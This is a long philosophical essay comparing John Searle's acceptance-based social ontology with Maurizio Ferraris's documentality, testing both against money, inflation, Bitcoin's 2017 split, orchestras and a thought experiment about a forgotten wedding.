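# Maurizio Ferraris and John Searle on intentionality, documents and social reality

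## What Searle and Ferraris each say makes a social fact

Social ontology is the philosophical study of what kind of thing a debt, a marriage, a banknote or a university is, and what keeps it in existence. John Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher of language and mind who taught for decades at Berkeley, gave the field its standard theory in the 1990s. Maurizio Ferraris, a philosopher at the University of Turin, has argued since 2005 for a rival theory he calls documentality.

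Searle and Ferraris start from the same puzzle. A chemist could analyse a twenty-euro note completely and find nothing that makes it money. The sound of someone saying "yes" is the same at a wedding and at the rehearsal. Yet the note is worth twenty euros and the couple are married, and anyone who thinks otherwise is mistaken. Searle says this is because people collectively accept the paper as money and the couple as married, while Ferraris says it is because people have done something together and a record of it remains.

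### Searle: acceptance

A fact can depend on people's attitudes for its existence without being a matter of opinion. Searle (2006) makes this point first in *Social Ontology* because the rest of his theory depends on it. A piece of paper's status as a twenty-dollar bill depends on the attitudes of everyone who uses such bills, but someone who denies that it is a twenty-dollar bill is still wrong.

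These attitudes are cases of intentionality, the mind's capacity to be about or directed at something. Beliefs, hopes, fears and perceptions all have it; intending to go to the cinema is only one example. Searle adds that some of these states take the form "we intend" rather than "I intend". A violinist in an orchestra, for example, intends to play her notes as her part of our playing the symphony. Searle considers "we intend" a basic form of thought and a biological capacity that other species share. He calls it collective intentionality and counts anything that involves it as a social fact, so a wolf pack's hunt is already a social fact.

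A banknote also needs what Searle calls a status function, which an object performs because a community accepts that it has a certain status. People can assign other functions to things that are physically suited to them, as when one person uses a stump as a chair or a group uses a log as a bench. Searle illustrates the difference with a parable. A community builds a wall around its dwellings, and the wall keeps people out because it is hard to climb. Over the years it decays until only a line of stones remains, which anybody could step over. If people go on treating the line as a boundary that they must not cross, the stones still keep people out, but because of their accepted status rather than their shape or weight. Searle thinks this step from the wall to the stones separates human institutions from anything other animals do together.

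Searle's general form for such cases is the constitutive rule "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper from the right printing works (X), for example, counts as a twenty-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). Constitutive rules make an activity possible, while other rules only regulate an activity that could exist without them. People could drive before there were rules about which side to keep to, but nobody could checkmate an opponent before there were rules of chess. In a Milan lecture published in De Vecchi's *Making the Social World* (2012), Searle admits that this formula looks too feeble to explain a civilisation. He replies that the rule can be applied again to its own results: certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, a certain sort of promise counts as entering a contract, and a certain sort of contract counts as getting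 married.

For Searle, a status gives people power in the form of rights, duties and permissions, which he calls deontic powers. He thinks these powers hold societies together because they give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. Someone who accepts that a house belongs to a neighbour has a reason to stay out of it, even if they would like to go in. Similarly, a driver with a parking ticket has a reason to pay it, though they usually don't want to.

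Deontic powers need language, at least in a broad sense that includes any kind of symbol. In Searle's example, a dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but cannot see a touchdown, because the scene is a touchdown only if people represent it as one. Searle's theory therefore rests on the declaration, a speech act in which a speaker makes something the case by representing it as being the case. Saying "The meeting is adjourned", for example, adjourns the meeting. By the time of the Milan lecture, Searle holds that representations with this logical form create and maintain all institutional reality. They don't require a rule or ceremony. If colleagues keep putting off decisions until Sally arrives, they have made her the boss. Declarations also account for the free-standing Y term, such as a corporation, where no physical thing serves as the X.

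Searle's account rests on what he calls the Background, which consists of the abilities, habits and know-how that are not about anything themselves but without which nobody could intend or accept anything. On this view, collective intentionality depends on something non-intentional. In *Constitutive Rules*, Ferraris (2018) complains, following Joshua Rust's book on Searle, that Searle has trouble explaining what this is. Ferraris proposes that it is a layer of records.

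### Ferraris: recorded acts

Ferraris (2006), in *Ontologia sociale e Documentalità*, divides objects into three kinds. Physical objects, such as lakes and tables, occupy space and time. Ideal objects, such as numbers and theorems, exist outside space and time. Both kinds exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. Social objects exist only if people think they do. They have a beginning and usually an end, and they take up very little space, roughly as much as a document does.

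Social facts are more than states of mind, though. Someone who decides to see a film and then changes her mind owes nobody anything. But if she has invited a friend, the invitation still exists after she changes her mind, so she has to tell him and give a reason.

Searle would agree with most of that. Both men build on J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who taught Searle and who pointed out that some utterances do things instead of describing them. They disagree about what makes the results last. The "yes" at a wedding takes a second, but the marriage may last fifty years, so something must sustain it, and Ferraris thinks Searle is wrong about what that is.

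Ferraris criticizes Searle's parable of a wall that crumbles but remains a boundary. He grants that this may happen now and then, but says it hardly explains the yellow line in a post office. If physical barriers gave rise to prohibitions, he argues, every wall would be a prohibition, yet people knock down walls in their own homes. In Berlin, the border existed before the wall. These are good objections to a theory on which walls cause borders, but Searle does not hold that theory. In his parable, the boundary lasts after the physical barrier is gone because people accept it, and the yellow line and the Berlin border also depend on acceptance. The parable does not explain how that acceptance outlives the people who built the wall. Their grandchildren have to learn from somewhere that the stones mean "keep out", and this gap leaves room for Ferraris's own account.

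Ferraris fills this gap in Searle's account with an idea from Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher of writing. On Ferraris's reading, Derrida argued in a 1971 essay that utterances like the wedding "yes" are fundamentally written acts, because without some record they would leave no marriages or constitutions behind. Searle replied in 1977, with some irritation, that Derrida had misunderstood Austin, and Derrida answered at great length. Ferraris thinks that Searle had a theory of social objects but could not find their physical side, and that Derrida had found it in the trace but made it part of a claim about everything, "il n'y a pas de hors-texte" ("there is nothing outside the text").

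Ferraris (2012), in *Intenzionalità e documentalità*, concedes that Searle was perfectly right to call Derrida's formula "nothing exists outside the text" false, since mountains and prime numbers exist without inscriptions. He amends it to "nothing *social* exists outside the text". Though a disciple of Derrida, Ferraris in *La lavagna universale* finds Derrida's own defences of the formula either banal (everything has a context) or more extravagant than the original.

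Ferraris's resulting rule is Object = Recorded Act, or "Inscribed Act" in his earlier writings. A social object is an act between at least two people, or between a person and a machine acting for someone, that has left a record on some medium, which may be marble, paper, a computer file or neurons. Ferraris places records on a scale that starts with the trace, a bare physical mark. A trace becomes a recording for a mind that can register it, an inscription when it has social value, and a document when it can acquire legal force. A signature or a PIN then ties it to a particular person. Fingerprints start as traces and move up the scale when police present them in court as evidence or an official transfers them to a passport.

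Neurons are the surprising entry, but Ferraris needs them because people made promises long before they could write and still make most of them aloud. Part of his argument is that philosophers have always pictured the mind as a writing surface, a tabula rasa, but their choice of metaphor doesn't show much. He gives a better argument in *Constitutive Rules*, where he says that a person's memory of making a promise is in their head but, unlike many other thoughts, is no longer entirely their own. This is presumably because someone else can hold them to the promise.

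Counting memory as a kind of record makes Ferraris's account harder to distinguish from Searle's. Remembering a promise is a mental state about a promise, so by Searle's definition it is a case of intentionality. When a social object is recorded only in people's heads, saying that they have recorded it and saying that they represent it as existing describe nearly the same thing about their brains.

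The difference between Searle and Ferraris is easier to see with paper documents. The economist Hernando de Soto noticed that in Egypt and many other countries, people hold land without title deeds, though their neighbours recognise it as theirs. Searle says that this acceptance gives the owners a status with deontic powers, but that the powers fail when the wider society wants proof, so the owners cannot borrow against the land. He groups deeds with wedding rings and police uniforms as "status indicators", signs of a status that exists by acceptance alone. That seems to understate the role of the deed, since a mortgage depends on it. Ferraris can treat the neighbours' memories as one record and the deed as a second, stronger one, which fits the facts better. But he must then explain why the bank honours the deed, and the obvious explanation is that bankers accept it.

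Ferraris has also strengthened his claim about records. In 2006 he held that recording is necessary for a social object but not sufficient. By 2018 he was calling documents sufficient as well, provided that there are also beings biologically like us, with senses and memory. The claim depends heavily on that condition, and he grants in the same paper that a record functions only within a network that includes the records in people's minds.

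Ferraris also names the two pictures in that paper. Searle's is the "manifest image", society as it appears to its members. When we pay for something, it feels as though the money is good because both parties believe it is. Ferraris thinks that a "deep image", made of recordings and documents, lies beneath this one, though he does not call the manifest image false. He also thinks that people have a poor understanding of how their own institutions work. They bet, promise and write wills with vague and often wrong ideas of the law, just as they dodge a falling stone without knowing the law of gravity. All of this is plausible, and Searle need not deny it. He remarks in the Milan lecture that status functions tend to work best when people are unaware of them.

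### A beer in Paris

Ferraris's favorite example comes from Searle. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle enters a Paris café, says "Un demi, Munich, à pression, s'il vous plaît", and marvels at how much that short sentence sets in motion. In *Documentality*, Ferraris calls this a "huge invisible ontology" of norms, prices, codes and rules, and argues that Searle has missed the special role documents play in it.

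On Searle's account, the scene consists of many status functions. The noises count as a French sentence, and the sentence counts as an order. The man with the tray counts as a waiter, which gives him a duty to bring the beer and no right to drink it. Once the customer has the beer, he has a debt, and handing over certain bits of paper and metal counts as settling it. All of this rests on attitudes that the customer and the waiter share with most of France, not on the physics of the glass. Neither of them needs to bring those attitudes to mind.

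Under Ferraris's rule, the scene at the same table depends on documents, including a price list, the waiter's employment contract, the café's licence and the foreign customer's passport. The order is an act between two people, and it lasts because the waiter remembers it or writes it on his pad.

Suppose the customer finishes his beer and decides not to pay. Both philosophers hold that he still owes the money. Searle says an obligation can continue even while everyone involved is asleep, but only because some linguistic means represents it. Ferraris would say that, while they sleep, this representation is on the pad. They disagree much less than the slogans suggest, since Ferraris is insisting that the representation Searle requires must exist somewhere.

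The price list has one advantage over the shared "we". Because Searle and the waiter are strangers, it is easier to believe that a printed price coordinates them than that they have formed a joint intention about the price of beer. But if the café went bankrupt, the list could still be legible in the window a year later, and nobody could order from it. Ferraris could answer that other records, such as a closure notice, would then outrank the list, but it is hard to say what makes one record outrank another without mentioning what people accept.

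### Who answered whom

Ferraris set out his case in two books, *Dove sei? Ontologia del telefonino* (2005), on the ontology of the mobile phone, and *Documentalità* (2009). Searle had plenty of chances to respond, including a June 2011 conference in Milan on his latest book, where both men spoke. Ferraris's paper in De Vecchi's edited volume attacks collective intentionality directly, while Searle's lecture lists only his own books as references.

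In October 2015 Searle came to Paris for "Web and Social Reality", a conference that Ferraris organised with three colleagues. One of them, the legal philosopher Angela Condello, interviewed him there on 18 October about legal theory, as she explains in *Some Remarks about Social Ontology and Law* (2017). Ferraris questioned Searle in a broadcast the following June, but according to FrancoAngeli's *Maurizio Ferraris intervista i filosofi John Searle e Julian Nida-Rümelin* (2016), the topic was realism, on which the two more or less agree. In *Literature and Language between Fiction and Non Fiction*, a 2017 interview for the Italian journal "allegoria", Condello and Toracca asked Searle what separates fiction from other discourse. He said it was the speaker's commitment to truth. Ferraris sent the journal a reply, *La lavagna universale*, which is mostly about Derrida, money and capital.

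Searle and Ferraris finally appeared together in *Il denaro e i suoi inganni* (2018), a short book on money that Condello edited. In his contribution, *Che cos'è il denaro?*, Searle (2018) argues that money is a status function. The English version, *Money, Social Ontology and Law* (2019) by Condello, Ferraris and Searle, has a separate chapter for each author, and its table of contents lists no reply by Searle. Condello (2018) wrote both parts of *Two Questions on the Ontology of Money*, an imaginary dialogue between the two men, as a synthesis of the joint book. Ardeth's *Keywords* index lists it under "money" as a "dialogue", so readers could easily mistake it for a real exchange.

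Searle debated his theory in print with the philosopher Barry Smith in *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003), and later credited Smith with the point about free-standing Y terms. But he seems never to have published an answer to documentality before he died on 17 September 2025 (Kuhn, 2025, *John Searle (1932-2025)*). The closest he came was in 2006, when, without mentioning Ferraris, he warned against confusing the record of a sum of money with the money. *La ontología social de John Searle frente a las críticas*, by Ramírez Murillo, argues that Searle's theory already has what it needs to meet Ferraris's objections.

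## Money: the joint book of 2018

Searle and Ferraris both treat money as the clearest case of a social object. Their joint book, *Il denaro e i suoi inganni* ("Money and Its Deceptions"), ends with an essay by Condello. Searle's essay expands an article he published in the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*. The enlarged English version adds an introduction and a conclusion, both by Condello. Condello's own chapter has a section on "cross-breeding" the two theories.

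The economist Riccardo De Bonis (2018) reviewed the Italian book under the same title, *Il denaro e i suoi inganni*. He notes that "deception" is Searle's word, while Ferraris prefers "enigma". In his journal article *Money*, Searle (2017) lists ten functions and features of money and several common mistakes about it. He thinks the most important mistake is the belief that money cannot work unless something backs it.

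People got that belief because banknotes began as promises to hand over gold or some other physical thing. Smith (2012) recounts in *How to Do Things with Documents* that banks then lent out several times what they held in reserve, and national banks began to hold each other's currencies in place of gold. One country's money now has value partly because its national bank holds the money of other countries, whose banks do the same. Smith thinks the arrangement works because people widely agree that it works.

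Ferraris doesn't believe in backing either. In *Constitutive Rules*, he denies that a banknote symbolizes the gold in Fort Knox. He also denies that it symbolizes the ideas in people's heads, because someone can have a lot of money and few ideas. One could object to both men that the state backs its currency by accepting it as payment for taxes. Searle could call this another case of acceptance, but acceptance by a tax office that can seize a person's property is rather different from a belief that everyone happens to share.

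### A banknote and a notched bone

Searle begins his essay with the piece of paper in front of him and asks why it is money. He calls himself an amateur in economics and proposes to define money first, then see which things meet the definition. People use money to pay for things, to store value and to measure prices. The paper's physical make-up doesn't enable it to do any of these jobs, so he concludes that money is a status function. This status gives the holder a power, which Hindriks describes in *The Social Ontology of Money*, quoting the 2017 article, as the power "to buy, pay and close debts". The power lasts as long as people recognise it. De Bonis summarises Searle as holding that money has value only because everyone thinks it does.

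Ferraris starts by asking what a banknote, a debit card and a phone have in common when a customer uses them to pay a restaurant bill. He answers that each involves a record of a quantity. He concludes that money is the recording of a numerical value, which acquires economic value by being a record. On this view, electronic payment didn't change the nature of money but made it easier to see.

He then applies the idea to older kinds of money. Shells, coins and sacks of salt all come in separate portions that people can count, divide and store, and coins are more convenient than salt because they take up less room. Gold is a good material for keeping records because it is malleable and doesn't rust. The state uses a banknote to authorise a citizen to buy, just as it uses a passport to authorise her to travel. Ferraris calls money the documents of the illiterate because most countries print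 their notes in different sizes and colours so that people who cannot read can tell them apart.

In *La lavagna universale*, Ferraris goes back to the Palaeolithic. Around 35,000 BC, someone in Africa cut notches into the Lebombo bone. The Ishango bone, from about 20,000 BC, has notches that were probably a lunar calendar. Ferraris points out that people could use the same technique to record debts, as they later did with counting stones, and he thinks writing began as a list of debts and credits. He jokingly calls this the blockchain of the Palaeolithic. A blockchain is a public ledger of transactions, with copies on many computers so that nobody can quietly erase a debt. Ferraris considers Bitcoin, the best-known currency that uses one, the purest form of money, because a bitcoin is only the trace of a transaction in the ledger, and he concludes that the document creates the value, not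 the other way round.

The historical part of this is partly right, since people recorded debts long before they had coins. De Bonis adds that Mesopotamian scribes were recording tax payments, debts and property titles in clay between about 3000 and 2500 BC, some two thousand years before the first coins appeared in Lydia, in what is now Turkey. The bones are much weaker evidence. Ferraris admits that nobody knows what the Lebombo notches were for, and a tally of nights can record a quantity without being money.

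Something must therefore distinguish a record that is money from one that isn't. Ferraris says that a valid record has to reflect the economic value of the goods or services that changed hands. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with his slogan, because if a record must reflect the value of a sack of barley, the barley had a value before anybody recorded it.

### Debts and bank balances

Searle's formula "X counts as Y in C" fits a banknote well, since the piece of paper is the X. Money in a bank account is harder to fit. In 1995, Searle wrote that money always needs some physical realisation, even if it is only "a blip on a computer disk". In their 2003 exchange, Smith and Searle argued about whether the blip is money. Smith argued that a blip can't be used to buy anything, and thought Searle had confused the record of a thing with the thing itself. Similarly, an IOU records a debt but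 isn't the debt, and many debts have no paper record. Smith also didn't think that traces in people's brains could be the debt, because destroying the traces wouldn't cancel it. He later called such cases free-standing Y terms.

One of Smith's examples is also a problem for Ferraris. A Dutch painting turns up in the cellars of the Lucca family in Genoa, ninety years after its owner met the family's representatives in Amsterdam. A ten-year investigation concludes that the family owns it, mainly because nobody else has a claim to it. Smith argues that if they own it now, they also owned it during the ninety years when no documents showed it. Ferraris could reply that the investigators must have found traces, but by Smith's account they relied on the absence of rival claims, which is not a record.

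Searle replied that the Y can outlast the X. Someone who makes a promise on Tuesday is still under an obligation on Friday, although the speech act is over. Searle called his formula a "useful mnemonic" and said that he could state the whole theory without it. He admitted, though, that his book was mistaken about bank balances. Magnetic traces and credit cards represent money but are not money themselves. He thought it would be fascinating to work out the role of these representations and hoped to do so one day, which is in effect what Ferraris's theory attempts.

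Searle's later solution was to move the status from the object to the person. Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, quotes him as saying that having a thousand dollars is a matter of having "certain deontic powers" rather than holding a wad of bills. This seems right for an ordinary bank account. The account holder exists physically, other people accept that she can spend a thousand dollars, and the bank's computers record the amount. But Searle loses the simple picture of people assigning a status to a physical thing, which was much of the theory's appeal.

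Hindriks thinks the change also leaves a puzzle about how money can have effects, such as a bank run, if the status belongs to nothing. He proposes that electronic money is purchasing power, a property of its owner, and that cash is a physical object. In his example, a man decides to become a hermit and throws all his banknotes into the air in the town square, giving up any claim to them. Until someone catches them, the notes belong to nobody but are still money, which they could not be if money were always a power that some person has.

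Smith later raised an objection about more complicated instruments, such as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank bundles loans, divides the bundle into slices with different levels of risk, and sells the slices to investors. Banks also built CDOs out of slices of other CDOs, and then repeated the process. Searle says that people can apply declarations repeatedly to the results of earlier ones, but Smith asks what those results are if nothing physical corresponds to them. Near the end of *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle called money and other such instruments "products of massive fantasy". Smith replies that Searle had confused losing value with not existing. A CDO whose price collapses is still a CDO, and anyone who claims that the Italian national debt doesn't exist is wrong. Searle should have agreed, since his theory began from the point that such facts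 are not matters of opinion.

Larue thinks Searle gave in to Smith too quickly. He argues that bank records are stored on physical servers, and that if every bank lost all its records, the money would disappear just as a burnt banknote does. His example, the collapse of the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, is a poor one because the blockchain still listed the missing coins after customers had lost control of them. But his general point is strong, because customers trying to recover their savings would have to turn to old statements, payslips and their own memories, all of which are records in Ferraris's sense.

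This makes Ferraris's account of debts look better than Searle's original one. A lender writes the debt in one column of a ledger, and no mysterious X is necessary. Ferraris also argues that if a phone were itself the money when someone pays with it, it would have two prices, its price in the shop and the amount its owner can currently spend with it. Still, none of this shows that a debt is identical to its record. A hundred copies of a bank statement don't multiply the deposit by a hundred. Smith makes a similar complaint about the claim that social objects are made of inscriptions, since the American constitution is surely not a heap of ink marks on parchment. He adds that traces in the brain might explain why people *feel* obliged to pay, but that Ferraris hasn't explained why they *are* obliged, and he doubts that anyone else has.

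### Printing more marks

One of Ferraris's objections to Searle concerns inflation. If collective intentionality gave money its value, he argues, people should get richer when a state prints more banknotes, but they get poorer. Everyone may agree that 1,000 marks is a lot of money, and soon afterwards it buys nothing. Ferraris says that an intentionality that produced this result would have to be "collectively masochistic".

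The objection confuses whether a note is money with how much it buys. Suppose a government doubles the number of notes while the supply of bread stays the same. Every baker still accepts the notes as money, but customers now have twice as many to spend, so the price of bread goes up without anyone having to intend it. According to De Bonis, Searle's essay separates the nominal value of money from its real value and explains that governments want low inflation to protect purchasing power. But Searle invited the misunderstanding by saying that money has value only because everyone thinks it does. That plausibly explains why a piece of paper is worth anything at all, but it can't explain why a loaf costs three euros.

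Ferraris's objection also applies to his own theory. If documents create value, a state that prints more documents should create more value. He can reply that his theory requires a valid record to reflect real goods and services, and that the extra notes reflect none. But a note from the second print run is physically and legally just like one from the first, so nothing written on it can make it invalid.

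De Bonis takes the German hyperinflation of 1923 as support for Searle's view. He describes a scene from Ingmar Bergman's film *The Serpent's Egg*, set in Berlin that November, when a packet of cigarettes costs four billion marks. A man at a bar puts down a bag full of banknotes while he drinks. When he bends down to pay, he finds that a thief has taken the bag and left the money on the floor. De Bonis says that inflation had made the Germans lose their collective intentionality towards money.

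The scene illustrates worthless money well, but it doesn't quite support that reading, because the man is about to pay for his drink with those notes, so the bar must still accept them. The marks have kept their status but lost nearly all their purchasing power. A currency can fall so far that people stop using it. Hindriks reports that the philosopher Francesco Guala would then deny that it is money, even if it remains the official currency. Larue objects to including success in the definition of money, because no currency works well for everybody all the time and nobody can say how well it must work to qualify. On either view, printing notes drove down their value first, and acceptance weakened afterwards. So De Bonis has shown that money can lose its acceptance, but not that this loss caused the inflation.

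### Enemy currency and financial crises

Ferraris also argues that if money depended on acceptance, it would be fragile, because people could withdraw their acceptance whenever they liked. He says people in the Middle Ages used money less because coins were scarce, not because they had agreed to give it up. He adds that an enemy's currency remains valid in wartime, as Ludwig Wittgenstein's father knew when he invested in the securities of the Entente powers. But Karl Wittgenstein died in January 1913, before the war began, so the anecdote is a shaky example of wartime finance.

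A merchant in Vienna in 1915 could reasonably value British pounds while hoping that Britain would lose the war, as long as he expected that someone, perhaps in Switzerland, would take them. This is a problem for any version of Searle's theory on which everyone who values a currency must belong to the "we" that accepts it. The pound's usefulness to him still depended on acceptance, because he could not have used it if people in Britain and elsewhere had stopped taking it. Documents also had limits in wartime. The Allied governments took control of securities that belonged to enemy nationals, so an Austrian could hold flawless British bonds and receive nothing.

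The charge of fragility fails for a similar reason. De Bonis explains that people accept a ten-euro note today because they expect someone else to accept it tomorrow. Anyone who stops accepting euros while the neighbours carry on only harms themselves. It is therefore very hard for one person to undo this acceptance, even though it consists only of what people expect of each other. But this sounds more like individuals watching each other than an orchestra playing together, and so is closer to Ferraris's picture of society than to Searle's.

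Financial crises raise a different problem, because nobody wants them. Vooys and Dick, in *Money and Mental Contents*, cite the philosopher Amie Thomasson's point that an economy can be in recession even if no one in it intends that. Ferraris concludes that collective intentionality can't determine the value of money. But unwanted results can come from things that people do accept. If each depositor accepts that the bank owes her money and rushes to withdraw it before the others do, they may ruin a bank that all of them wanted to save. Searle needs acceptance to explain why deposits and debts exist, but not to explain every consequence of having them.

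The crisis of 2008 supports Ferraris's view better than the argument he uses. Hernando de Soto blamed it less on bad loans, which had always existed, than on bad paperwork. A bank can trace an ordinary mortgage through its documents to a house, but Smith explains that nobody could reconstruct the chain for many of the derivatives that banks had built out of mortgages, so investors couldn't find out what they owned. The missing records did real damage, which would be hard to describe using only the idea of acceptance.

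### One ledger, two currencies

Bitcoin ought to be Ferraris's strongest case, since it has no coin, vault or central bank and almost nothing else besides the ledger. In August 2017, however, the ledger split. Some people running the network wanted bigger blocks so that it could handle more payments, and they began using software with different rules. Their branch became Bitcoin Cash. Both currencies have the same history up to the split, and anyone who had ten bitcoins before it had ten of each afterwards. But a bitcoin was soon selling for several times as much as a unit of Bitcoin Cash.

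Someone who bought ten bitcoins in 2015 and never touched them again has the same entry for that purchase on both ledgers, yet her coins on one are worth far more than her coins on the other. If the document created the value, they should be worth the same. Ferraris could answer that the ledgers differ in their later entries, and that other records also matter, such as the rules in the software and the price lists of exchanges. He would be right, but the later records differ because miners, traders and shops chose which branch to follow, and nothing in the shared history determined their choice. Anyone can copy the ledger again and start a third currency, but it will be worthless unless other people want it.

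Searle's account doesn't fit the split perfectly either. The difference in price reflects demand, as the price of bread does, and doesn't show that only one of the currencies has the status of money. The users never formed a single "we". They quarrelled, and each side claimed to have the real Bitcoin. Ferraris's complaint that Searle makes society look too harmonious seems fair here. Searle can say that two groups came to accept two currencies, but only once the users have divided into those groups.

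Ferraris can maintain that records are sufficient only because he concedes that they work in a network that extends into people's minds. Once that network includes what traders want and expect, it contains a great deal of intentionality. Vooys and Dick use an example to show why it must include these attitudes. Someone who accepts a five-dollar bill because she can spend it later is taking it as money. If she accepts the same bill because its colours suit her living room, she is bartering for a decoration. The printing is the same in both cases, but her reason for taking the bill is different. The two argue that any adequate theory of money has to mention such attitudes, but that it need not accept all of Searle's commitments.

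### Money as memory

De Bonis sees no conflict between the two essays. He thinks Searle describes what economists call trust, and Ferraris describes the record-keeping that developed alongside it, from clay tablets through medieval ledgers to the blockchain. As money changed from barley to coins, notes and bank deposits, people needed more trust and better records. This is a fair account of how money developed, but the philosophers can't simply both be right. Ferraris says in *Constitutive Rules* both that collective intentionality doesn't exist and that documents make it possible. De Bonis can reconcile the two essays only by accepting the second claim and rejecting the first.

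De Bonis also compares Ferraris with the American economist Narayana Kocherlakota, who argued in the 1990s that "money is memory". He meant that a complete record of everyone's past dealings would let people do anything they can do with money. A shopkeeper who could look up everything a customer had ever given and received would not need the customer's banknotes. This is close to Ferraris's view that a banknote is a convenient kind of record. But for the record to replace money, the shopkeeper must also be willing to hand over goods because of what it contains.

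Hindriks discusses a thought experiment by J. P. Smit, Filip Buekens and Stan du Plessis that has the same structure. The inmates of a prison use cigarettes as money, and all of them are unusually honest and have exceptionally good memories. When a guard steals five cigarettes from one prisoner, the others decide to treat him as though he still had them. Smit and his colleagues conclude that he has lost no money, so the cigarettes were only a way of keeping count. Hindriks replies that among less honest and more forgetful prisoners, he would have lost money. Either fault would have been enough, because forgetful prisoners couldn't say how many cigarettes he was owed and dishonest ones would refuse to honour the debt.

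## An orchestra and a forgotten wedding: can records replace shared intentions?

People can deal with each other through money without doing anything together. Orchestras and football teams, Searle's examples of collective intentionality, are harder for Ferraris to explain because their members seem to share an aim. In *Constitutive Rules*, Ferraris answers that the sheet music and the conductor unite the musicians, while the coach's plans and the rules of football unite the team. He adds that conductors, coaches and generals would be useless if the people they lead really had a collective intention.

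### Scores, votes and borders

The remark about conductors is a weak argument. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs both intend to get it to the bottom, but one of them still has to call out when to turn. Players who all intend to perform a symphony also have to agree on a tempo, and a conductor is a convenient way to do that. The Orpheus Chamber Orchestra in New York has no conductor, and its players settle matters like tempo in rehearsal.

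The sheet music is better evidence. Forgione (2024), in *Language and deontology in social ontology*, explains that for Searle a player can bring about only her own part of the performance. She doesn't need to know the details of what the others intend, but she must believe that they share the goal and will do their parts. An oboist has good reason to believe this if everyone around her has a printed part for the same symphony. But if forty students practise alone in separate rooms from the same edition, they have the right documents and still aren't performing the symphony, because none of them takes her playing as a contribution to something they are doing together.

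Ferraris could point to film studios, which sometimes record the strings and the brass on different days and have an engineer combine them. The audience hears an orchestra, though the players may never have met. The score and a metronome track in their headphones coordinated them, as a shared intention does in a concert hall. So records can be enough to produce the sound of people playing together, but they don't turn the separate sessions into a joint performance.

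Ferraris also complains that nobody can say where collective intentionality is. Feis (2010), in *Maurizio Ferraris, Documentare la documentalità prima del collasso ontologico*, reports a related argument from *Documentalità*. If collective intentionality explained how societies change, nobody would need votes or opinion polls, because asking one person would be enough. Searle's answer to both points is that each violinist has the intention in her own brain, in the form "we are playing", and can be wrong about what the others are thinking.

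The charge of vagueness is harder to dismiss. Davies (2014), in *What Documents Cannot Do*, rejects both theories and describes himself as "deeply in the dark" about what collective intentionality might be. He thinks that the shared intentions of musicians and footballers derive from earlier social facts about their aims, and so can't explain social facts in general. He is right about football, because nobody could intend to play it before it existed. His argument is less convincing for two strangers pushing a stalled car, who need no institution or document. Ferraris himself grants that collective intentionality explains a walk or a picnic, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it doesn't exist.

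His third example is a court. Italian courts rule "in the name of the Italian people", and Ferraris says this only means that the decision follows the law and isn't arbitrary. "The court ruled" means that all or most of the judges voted that way. Searle can agree, because people can share intentions without forming a group agent over and above its members, as Ramírez Murillo points out in *La ontología social de John Searle frente a las críticas de Maurizio*. If five judges split three to two, the dissenters don't intend the verdict, but they accept that three votes settle it, and they probably know where to find the voting rule in writing.

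Ramírez Murillo quotes a passage from *Making the Social World* in which Searle concedes that collective recognition of money can simply consist in each person recognising it and knowing that the others do. On his account, only cooperation, as in an orchestra, requires a "we intend" that can't be reduced to individual attitudes. Much of Ferraris's attack therefore targets a view that Searle no longer held about the institutions Ferraris cares about most.

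Finally, Ferraris objects that Searle describes a harmonious society, when social life has been full of conflict since the *Iliad*. Raspa (2012), in *Descrizione e critica del mondo sociale*, supports him with the example of a settler who marks out a boundary on other people's land and defends it by force. The boundary exists, although the people who lived there never agreed to it. Searle had said that even two boxers cooperate in staging a fight, and Raspa asks whether a war is then cooperation in mutual destruction.

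Searle's main reply is that recognition doesn't imply approval. People who hate a dictator may still recognise him as head of the government. Ramírez Murillo adds that impostors depend on the shared intentions of others. Someone who joins a football match to steal the ball, for example, needs the rest to be playing football. These replies work for the dictator and the impostor, but the settler's victims may not recognise his boundary at all. For them it is like the intact wall in Searle's parable, because physical force keeps them out, in this case the settler's gun. The boundary has a status only among the settlers, who respect each other's fences and sell each other the land. Searle can describe this, but his "we" then includes only the settlers, and he says little about how they defeated their victims.

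Raspa's other example is a migrant in Italy, who needs papers to ask for asylum and may destroy papers to avoid deportation. The law makes him an illegal immigrant without his consent, just as a law against the mafia doesn't require the consent of mafiosi. When a residence permit expires, a legal worker becomes an illegal one overnight. This fits Ferraris's view, since the man's status changes even if nobody is thinking about him. But it changes because police and employers follow a rule about expiry dates. In 2020, during the pandemic, Italy extended permits that were about to run out, so cards stayed valid for months past their printed dates. Ferraris could reply that the extension was itself a document, and he and Searle would then both be describing the same event correctly.

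### The wedding that everyone forgot

In *Documentalità*, Ferraris imagines a wedding in a world without writing, where everyone present has Alzheimer's disease. They perform the ceremony correctly, and the couple is married. The next morning the spouses wake up and wonder who they are. As Feis reports, Ferraris holds that a social object no longer exists once all memory and record of it are gone. But if there had been a marriage certificate and someone came across it, Ferraris says, the marriage would come back to life. If someone found it after both spouses had died, it would turn out that the two had really been married without knowing it.

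Forgione replies that the ceremony, not the certificate, made the marriage. The couple became husband and wife when the last word was spoken, even if they forgot it a second later, and the certificate depends on that ceremony having taken place. Following Searle, he holds that obligations come from language, because anyone who makes a promise in a shared language takes on a public commitment. He can imagine a world with marriages but no documents, but he can't imagine marriages without language.

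This is a good account of how the marriage began, but Ferraris doesn't deny that it began. He asks what keeps it going. Searle's own theory makes that question hard for Forgione to answer, because Searle says a status lasts only while people accept it, and by morning nobody accepts these two as married.

Searle can reply with an example from *The Construction of Social Reality*, in which a banknote falls from the press into a crack in the floor. Nobody ever uses it or thinks about it, but it is still money, because people accept the general rule that such notes are money. The couple's neighbours, who weren't at the wedding, may likewise accept that anyone who goes through the ceremony is married until death or divorce. On that view the couple are still married, and if the wife marries someone else she commits bigamy, though nobody can ever find out. This is strange, but no stranger than the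 case of the Genoese family that owned a painting for ninety years without knowing it. Searle and Ferraris agree that the marriage would be over if the neighbours forgot the rule as well.

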